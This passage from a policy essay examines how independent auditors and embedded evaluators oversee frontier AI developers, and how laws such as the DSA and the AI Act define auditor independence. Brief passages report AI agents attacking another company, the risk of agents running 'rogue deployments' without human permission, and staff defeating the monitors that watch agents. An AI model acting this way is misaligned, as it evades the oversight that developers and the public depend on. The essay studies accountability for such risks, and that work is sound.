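Critics can object that these methods suit aircraft software because engineers can state what it should do. The spoiler software in the earlier example had a requirement that engineers could test with a few cases. A large AI model has no comparable specification. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no reviewer can match one group of them to a requirement such as "do not help anyone build a weapon". That requirement is also vague, because even a chemistry lesson might help slightly.

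The objection is right about the model itself, but a developer also runs ordinary software around it. This includes programs that control who can use the model, record what it does, block certain requests or shut it down. These programs can have precise specifications, and independent engineers can verify them in the usual way. For example, if a developer promises that no agent can delete its own activity logs, a tester can try to make an agent delete them.

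Auditors can also check the developer's process, which doesn't require a specification for the model. They can ask whether the company ran the tests its safety policy required, whether it ran them on the version it released, whether anyone changed the limit for acceptable risk after seeing the results, and who approved the release. With good records, these questions have fairly definite answers. A developer that skipped a promised test has broken its commitment even if the model turns out to be harmless.

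The Boeing and PIP disasters show how little a process audit can prove about the product. Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and PIP's quality system passed its audits for years. A process audit cannot remove risks that the process was never designed to find. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system has a serious fault, and a quarter of that risk comes from process failures, such as a skipped test or a switched version. If a process audit catches and reports 76% of those failures and none of the other faults, a system that passes still has a 16.8% chance of a serious fault. If the audit caught every process failure, the chance would still be 15.8%.

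An AI developer may also change its product many times during the months an auditor needs to examine it. Aviation has not fully solved the problem of product changes either. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models. The inspector general still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed products as open.

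Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one stops holding. A finding might cover one version of a model, without internet access and with a particular filter in place. If the developer then connected the model to the internet, the finding would expire and the auditor would review the change. This would stop developers from advertising out-of-date results, but it requires someone to judge which changes matter. Boeing's engineers made a similar judgment about MCAS and got it wrong, so developers should have to report all changes to the auditor, even those they consider minor.

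The lack of an agreed pass mark is harder to work around. Until there is one, an auditor can hold the developer to a limit the developer published before the tests. This prevents the developer from changing the limit to fit the results, but not from choosing a lenient one. Someone else therefore has to judge the limit and the assumptions behind it, as the FAA must now do with assumptions about pilots. For instance, if a developer's safety case depends on staff noticing and stopping a misbehaving agent within ten minutes, the auditor can run unannounced drills and time them. The drills would show whether the staff are that fast, but not how much damage the agent could do in that time.

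## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An auditor must already be inside the company to run unannounced drills. Outside evaluators rarely worked inside AI companies until autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some of them desks, devices and access to internal records. These arrangements are the best test so far of the two grounds for trust, because embedded evaluators gain access by moving closer to the developer they have to judge.

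### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the main passage. Under the proposal, every frontier company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow AI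 development verifiable, and he committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged on 12 September to treat outside evaluators like employees. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a weaker promise, which let them partner with outside evaluators without treating them that way. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, the company described it as meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a retreat from the pledge, but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

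### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes them in Ukrainian. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. METR may publish reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, communications with lawyers and details of how its models are built.

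METR may also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. Anthropic therefore risks public criticism if it misuses its right to redact. How much it can remove still depends on how broadly it reads its categories. One of them, details of how a model is built, might cover much of what a safety evaluator needs to explain.

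Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited publishing rights than it gives METR. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers who see that an "independent evaluator" has examined an Anthropic model therefore need to know which one, because the others lack METR's freedom to publish.

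Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its tools does depend on the company operationally, at least in the ordinary sense.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

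OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
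| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models | Six weeks, unpaid, starting in early December |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | How to monitor and correct models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is hard to call an audit because the company does it mainly for the developer. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

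OpenAI's pilot with Transluce falls well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

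Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information. More seriously, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will examine at least one. Those models are a main reason for putting evaluators inside a company. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors could act on a fault that the public never hears about. In the earlier formula, r (the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has found) may be high for the directors, but for the public it is zero unless the fault also appears in a released model.

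Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher mentioned that a team had skipped a promised test, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in OpenAI's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

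This rule has a reasonable purpose, since a single employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a further restriction that is harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report something her managers would prefer to keep quiet therefore has little reason to contact Apollo. Boeing's representatives had a similar difficulty when their contact with the FAA went through company managers.

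Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

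Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a protection that other evaluators could copy. Apollo has "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted assessment as a complete one, though they do not give Apollo better evidence.

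Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's own systems. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. After these incidents, a developer could fairly ask an evaluator to work on secure company devices, but it would not need to restrict which employees the evaluator can talk to.

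### What METR found at Anthropic

OpenAI's pilots were just beginning in late 2026, so the fullest evidence about embedded work comes from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but paid no fee.

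Although METR got more access than it expected, Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. The review was therefore closer to an inspection of the company's records than to a test of its models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation used an index of scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of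 the speed-up.

These numbers are uncertain, but METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which no outsider could have done. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

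Anthropic's public statement gave readers a more reassuring impression than the private figures justified, though it was not false. METR noticed the discrepancy because it could read both versions, and then published it.

METR had already criticised the company on the same subject with much less access. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. But METR told readers to rely on the first review, which assessed the report as METR had originally received it. This was a good precaution, because a developer could otherwise fix its argument after an auditor found the flaws and leave the public with only the favourable review.

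### Redactions with and without a veto

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. According to METR, the company's stated reason was that the confidential details could help competitors speed up. METR wrote that its readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

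This assessment was not a good test of the terms Anthropic announced in October, because METR started work in August, before Amodei's pledge, and reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories. Anthropic's examples include customers' data and legal advice, but the full list may be longer. Information about how to speed up research doesn't clearly fit with these examples, although some of it might reveal how a model is built. If the categories are as narrow as Anthropic suggests, METR's next assessment of the same subject should contain much more of the evidence.

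By contrast, METR's review of 20 October covered another section of Anthropic's August risk report under the older terms. Anthropic had a veto over this review but made no redactions. It probably had little to remove, because the reviewers had seen only the company's own report.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | Anthropic's report | Internal records, private reports and staff |
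| Anthropic's formal power over publication | Veto | Redaction of any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor guide to an evaluator's freedom. A report may have no redactions because the evaluator was free to publish everything, or because she learned nothing that the developer wanted to hide. A veto over the whole report is worse than a right to redact parts of it, even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who knows about the veto may soften her report in advance, and readers cannot see what she left out.

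### How the need for good relations shaped METR's work

In its report on the spring 2026 pilot with four developers, METR acknowledges that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design and decisions along the way.

Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw without public disclosure. METR first prepared a private report for each company, so a company could read the findings before deciding whether to stay. Suppose 100 companies joined such an exercise and the evaluator found serious faults at 15 of them, but eight of those 15 withdrew. The public would see serious faults at seven of the remaining 92 companies, or about 8% instead of 15%. Four companies completed the real pilot, and readers can't know whether another started it and left.

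METR also contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons to, and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, which might have been the most useful information for a hospital choosing a supplier or a legislator deciding which company needs closer attention.

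METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question. A careful researcher with no relationship to protect might have done the same. The silent exit and the reluctance to contest redactions are more worrying, because they could have affected claims that were both accurate and important.

Even so, METR published a conclusion that the companies probably didn't welcome. It judged that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR stands by its findings and wants future assessments to have clearer rules about what companies must disclose. METR's candour about the pressure on it helps readers decide how far to discount the results, but doesn't remove that pressure.

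### The case against METR's independence

AP (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group" when it reported the November findings. Gyges had raised four main objections to that description in September, a month before Anthropic published its terms.

The first objection concerns evaluators' friendships with AI company staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. The accountants' code would count such ties as a familiarity threat, but whether an auditor must withdraw would depend on who knows whom and how well. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. This would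 cost little compared with an embedded assessment and would give readers more useful information than METR's general warning.

The second objection concerns money. METR refuses fees but accepts tokens, which Gyges points out are AI companies' main product. Gyges also traces indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the organisation from which METR separated. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

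Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR's donors had also committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a single grant the size of the RAND money would not decide whether METR survived, which weakens the link. But METR's ban on money from developers and their employees would not exclude an outside investor who gains when Anthropic's shares rise. METR could close that gap by publishing which of its large donors hold such shares.

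Critics also point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. Many people in AI safety come from the movement, as does much of the field's funding, including Coefficient Giving's. A shared background might make an evaluator lenient towards friends at Anthropic, or too ready to see catastrophic risk. These biases would push a risk assessment in opposite directions, but readers cannot assume that they cancel out. Evaluators from other backgrounds would be a better safeguard, especially if they asked different questions as well as reaching different answers.

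Gyges's third objection is that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. The November assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks, enough to compare two versions of a report and analyse a set of benchmark scores. That would not be enough time to do everything in Amodei's proposal, which included verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and examining training. Anthropic now hosts six METR employees, still a much smaller team than the understaffed FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

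Small teams can still find important faults if their task is narrow. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in October and also found new weaknesses. METR's small size is therefore a stronger reason not to treat it as a general supervisor than to distrust its findings on specific questions.

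The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. This seems the most serious objection, though Gyges ranks it lowest. METR would have no right to stay even if the friendships faded and it hired more people. It has some bargaining power, because expelling it would embarrass a company that had publicly promised to admit it. But letting an agreement expire quietly, or inviting a gentler evaluator the next year, would attract much less attention.

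Gyges also accuses Amodei of deliberately misleading the public by comparing METR to a bank regulator. The essay gives no evidence about Amodei's intentions, and one can reject the comparison without making that accusation.

### Publication control at other evaluators

In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent auditors could publish. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators. OpenAI defended cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information. Two days after the summary appeared, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR.

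Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but it does not require control over the whole report. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can list the kinds of information it needs to protect and leave the rest to the evaluator. A company that still insists on approving evaluators' reports should therefore have to explain what such a list would fail to protect. It could answer that a new evaluator has not yet shown that it can handle secrets, which might justify an approval right with a fixed end date.

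### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Both Amodei and Anthropic compared embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. The comparison is fair for daily work, since both sit near the people they examine, read internal records and learn how the institution operates between formal reports. But bank examiners have legal powers, as in the United States.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
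|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examining body? | The law gives the role to a public regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can send the examiners away? | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who decides which records they see? | The regulator, which can demand them | Anthropic can refuse requests | OpenAI decides on requests for further access |
| Who can order the company to change? | The regulator | Nobody at METR | Nobody at Transluce |
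| Who reads the findings? | Mainly the regulator and the bank | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full |

The largest practical difference is the power to compel an examination. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A bank could not decline an examination by its regulator. Embedding METR gave the public a closer look at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

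Someone other than management could choose the evaluator without a new law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee can hear complaints about access and redactions. Both bodies are part of the companies' own governance, so their involvement would resemble managerial independence inside an engineering firm more than public regulation, but it would still prevent the managers under review from making every decision about the review.

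METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, which is that it publishes its findings. Regulators keep most bank examination findings confidential, so the public usually learns about a bank's weaknesses only after something goes wrong. When METR publishes, other experts can criticise its reasoning and Anthropic has to answer in public. This partly makes up for METR's lack of authority, provided that the redactions leave enough for outsiders to discuss.

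Legal powers are of little use if examiners hesitate to use them. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. An AI regulator with resident examiners could make the same mistake, though it would at least have legal powers that METR lacks.

### How the arrangements score

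The table below rates each arrangement on the eight kinds of separation and the main elements of professional accountability. "Strong" means the arrangement largely removes the developer's influence or provides the relevant check on the evaluator, and "weak" means it does little of either.

| Component | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Strong: METR is a nonprofit | Strong for METR and Transluce, less certain for Goodfire |
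| Revenue | Partial: no fee, but free tokens | Partial: Transluce takes no fee, while Apollo usually charges developers |
| Selection and dismissal | Weak: Anthropic chose METR and can end its access | Weak: OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's staff |
| Scope and method | Partial: METR controls its methods, but Anthropic can refuse requests | Partial: assessors work within agreed scopes |
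| Publication | Fairly strong under the October terms, weaker in the November assessment | Partial: redactions, possible delays and limits on internal-only models |
| Personnel | Partial: no shares, but few experts come from outside the same field | Partial: OpenAI has rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| Social closeness | Weak: METR acknowledges strong ties to AI companies | Weak for METR, which has the same ties there |
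| Premises and equipment | Weak: Anthropic's offices, laptops and tools | Weak: OpenAI's site and devices, though Transluce can use some of its own tools |
| Qualifications | Weak: expertise, but no recognised licence | Weak, for the same reason |
| Duties and code of conduct | Partial: METR's own published policies | Partial: Transluce will report its conditions under AEF-1 |
| Records | Partial: METR lists important evidence it could not discuss | Partial: Transluce will list refused requests |
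| Outside inspection | Weak: no overseer re-examines METR's work | Weak: a board committee sees Transluce's full report, but it belongs to OpenAI |
| Penalties for bad work | Weak: mainly damage to reputation | Weak, for the same reason |

METR has better publication terms at Anthropic than any OpenAI has offered, but both companies still have the power to choose and dismiss their evaluators. The Gujarat reform changed this part of the arrangement first. An outside body could choose the evaluators without reducing the access that makes embedded work valuable, as long as the company had to admit whoever that body chose.

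Embedding can be worthwhile despite these weaknesses. In the earlier example, an honest evaluator with poor access found 30% of faults and reported 95% of those, or 28.5% of all faults. Suppose embedding doubles the share it finds to 60%, but friendships and redactions reduce the share it reports to 70%. The public is still better off, because the evaluator now reports 42% of all faults. Embedding does worse only if the evaluator reports fewer than 47.5% of the faults it finds. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August figures is a good sign, but one unwelcome finding cannot establish the share of its findings that METR reports, because outsiders do not know how many others it withheld.

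Given the low scores for accountability, an embedded evaluator also faces a much greater penalty for disclosing too much than for disclosing too little. Revealing a trade secret breaks its agreement and will probably end its access. But if it overlooks or understates a dangerous fault, no licensing body investigates and the developer has no reason to complain. An outside inspector with the right to read the unredacted report and the evaluator's notes could correct some of this imbalance without making any secrets public.

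## How laws define an independent AI auditor

METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic can end. A law, by contrast, can require a company to undergo an audit every year and disqualify auditors whose ties to the company are too close. Some recent laws do both, while others mention outside evaluators without defining them or let developers assess themselves.

### Five sets of rules

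The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the main conditions, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed procedures.

The DSA now applies to ChatGPT because the Commission added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The period covered by a first audit begins four months after designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first report may not be due until about December 2027.

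The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets employers use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and ethnic group, but the law sets no pass mark.

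The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, private assessors like the one that approved PIP's breast implants, to assess some "high-risk" systems. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety policies.

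| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 | AI Act (notified bodies) | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | No conflict of interest, and no fee that depends on the result | No direct or material indirect stake in the employer or vendor | Independent of the developer, its competitors and others with a stake in the system | No financial dependence on the developer | No rule |
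| Other services | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and after | No part in developing, distributing or using the tool | No design work or conflicting consultancy | No operational dependence on the developer | No rule |
| Rotation | After 10 years in a row | None | None | None | None |
| Who appoints | The platform | The employer or vendor | The developer, from bodies that a state has designated | The developer | The developer, if it uses an evaluator |
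| Qualifications | Proven expertise, which the platform checks | None | A national authority checks competence | Expertise in the risk and in testing, and good security | None |
| Liability | No special rule | Fines for the employer, not the auditor | Compulsory insurance, and possible loss of designation | No special rule | Fines for the developer, not the evaluator |
| Publication | The report, without confidential details | A summary of the results | Certificate details for some systems, not the assessment | A summary by the developer, where needed | How far outside evaluators were involved |

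### The audited company chooses its auditor

All five sets of rules let the audited company choose its auditor. The delegated regulation requires the platform itself to check that an auditor is independent before hiring it, so a platform that wants a lenient auditor is the first to judge whether that auditor qualifies.

Once the audit begins, the DSA bars the platform from influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions and requires it to provide access to all relevant data, staff and premises. METR and Transluce have no right to such access at the companies that host them. The auditor must attach its contract with the platform to the report, so outsiders can look for terms that limited the work. Contracts between AI developers and their evaluators usually stay private.

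The ban on other services is fairly broad. The European Commission says it covers advice on internal controls and even a one-off test of a platform's content moderation, but should not exclude firms that audit the platform's accounts. EY was already the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent company when it audited their platforms under the DSA. Such a firm may earn far more from the financial audit than from the DSA audit, and a harsh report could put both contracts at risk. The ten-year limit offers little protection against this conflict of interest. PIP's fraud lasted about nine years, so a similar limit would not have forced a change of auditor.

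*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) compares the DSA with Britain's Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator, Ofcom, appoint an outside "skilled person" to report on a platform at the platform's expense. When Ofcom makes the appointment, the platform cannot reward a lenient expert with another contract. However, Ofcom decides case by case whether to ask for a report, whereas the DSA requires an audit every year.

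### Where the AI Act allows self-assessment

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a developer must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, the developer does this assessment itself. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, treat this as a form of internal audit. They also object that the Act, unlike the DSA, gives outside researchers no right to the data they would need to check the developer's work.

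A hiring tool needs an outside auditor in New York City but not in the EU, where the developer can assess its own tool. The EU assessment covers much more than New York's bias audit, which an auditor can complete without checking whether the tool identifies good employees.

A notified body must assess an AI system in two main situations. The first is when the developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, has not fully applied the official European technical standards. Developers who have fully applied them may assess their own systems. The second is when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices.

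Notified bodies are the most closely supervised auditors in the table. A national authority checks their competence and independence before designating them, monitors them afterwards, and can suspend or withdraw the designation. Notified bodies may examine the developer's training data and, where necessary, the model itself. But the developer chooses which body to hire and pays its fee, as PIP did.

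None of this has been properly tested yet. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models if they sign the code of practice's chapter on safety and security. The Act does not require notified bodies to assess general-purpose models. Under the code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. This goes further than the DSA's wording, but the code does not specify how large a fee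 would make an evaluator dependent.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because there are so few qualified evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. A developer that offered poor terms might also find no evaluator willing to accept them.

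The code is more generous to evaluators who study a model after its release. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of them free access and not to retaliate against them for publishing, provided the evaluators follow basic rules on security and disclosure. A pre-release evaluator who fears losing access to the next model would also value such a promise.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York State's RAISE Act requires an audit. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved before each release. It does not define an independent evaluator. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, but a false statement can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, broadly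 follows California's approach.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

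No established licence for frontier evaluators exists, so requiring one could exclude competent evaluators such as METR along with incompetent ones. This is a practical reason to require no licence, but a law could instead license evaluators provisionally while an accreditation scheme develops.

### Separation, accountability or neither

The AI Act's notified bodies come closest to accountable professionals, although the organisation is accountable rather than a named auditor. The rules bar a notified body from having ownership ties to the AI providers it assesses or consulting for them, but allow those providers to choose and pay it. The main weakness of the rules is that they cover so few AI systems.

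The DSA tries to make auditors independent mainly by separating them from the platforms they audit. It restricts the other services they can provide to the platform, bans fees that depend on the audit's result, prohibits platforms from interfering and requires audit reports to be published, but it lets the platform hire the auditor. No authority licenses DSA auditors or has the job of re-examining their work, so their professional accountability has to come from outside the DSA. The large accounting firms answer to their own professional bodies, but a technology start-up that does an audit badly may face no professional consequences.

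New York City's Local Law 144 requires only limited separation between auditors and the companies whose tools they audit. Under rules the city issued in 2023, an auditor may not have worked on the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or hold a significant stake in either. Anyone else capable of impartial judgment can do the audit, and the rules require no examination, licence or experience.

The code of practice also relies on separation, with a strong definition of independence but generous exceptions. The California and New York State laws rely instead on disclosure, which helps only if readers can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The White House Accord, which is a pledge rather than a law, has the same limitation.

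### Who audited the large platforms

The DSA audits provide the most evidence of how such rules work, with two rounds complete and a third under way. Terzis and colleagues warned in 2024 that traditional audit firms might dominate the field and set its standards. EY, Deloitte and KPMG then carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. FTI Consulting and Holistic AI carried out the other two audits, of X and Wikipedia respectively.

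The auditors seemed strict at first sight. In the first round, 18 of the 19 platforms received negative reports (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, *From regulation to reality*, 2024). In the second, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion (KPMG, *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, 2026). Of the other four, Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December 2025.

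These verdicts are less informative than they look, because failing a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose an auditor examines 70 obligations and a platform has a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. The chance of passing them all is 0.94⁷⁰, or about 1.3%. In its response to its 2025 audits, Google (2025) complained that every service received a negative opinion even though EY had found its services compliant with 94% of the audited obligations.

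Google is right that the overall verdict barely distinguishes a careless platform from a careful one. The rule does stop an auditor from hiding one serious failure among dozens of passes, but the conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Of these individual conclusions, 11% were negative in the first round and 6% in the second.

KPMG, a DSA auditor, presents this as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have improved, but the figures leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors withhold judgment on the obligations that platforms are most likely to have breached, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platforms haven't changed. The share also depends on how conclusions are counted. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform, but its auditor judged each article of the law as a whole, and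 KPMG counted each negative judgment against every obligation in the article.

### What the auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors often declined to judge obligations that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Neither firm gave a conclusion on the core duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections.

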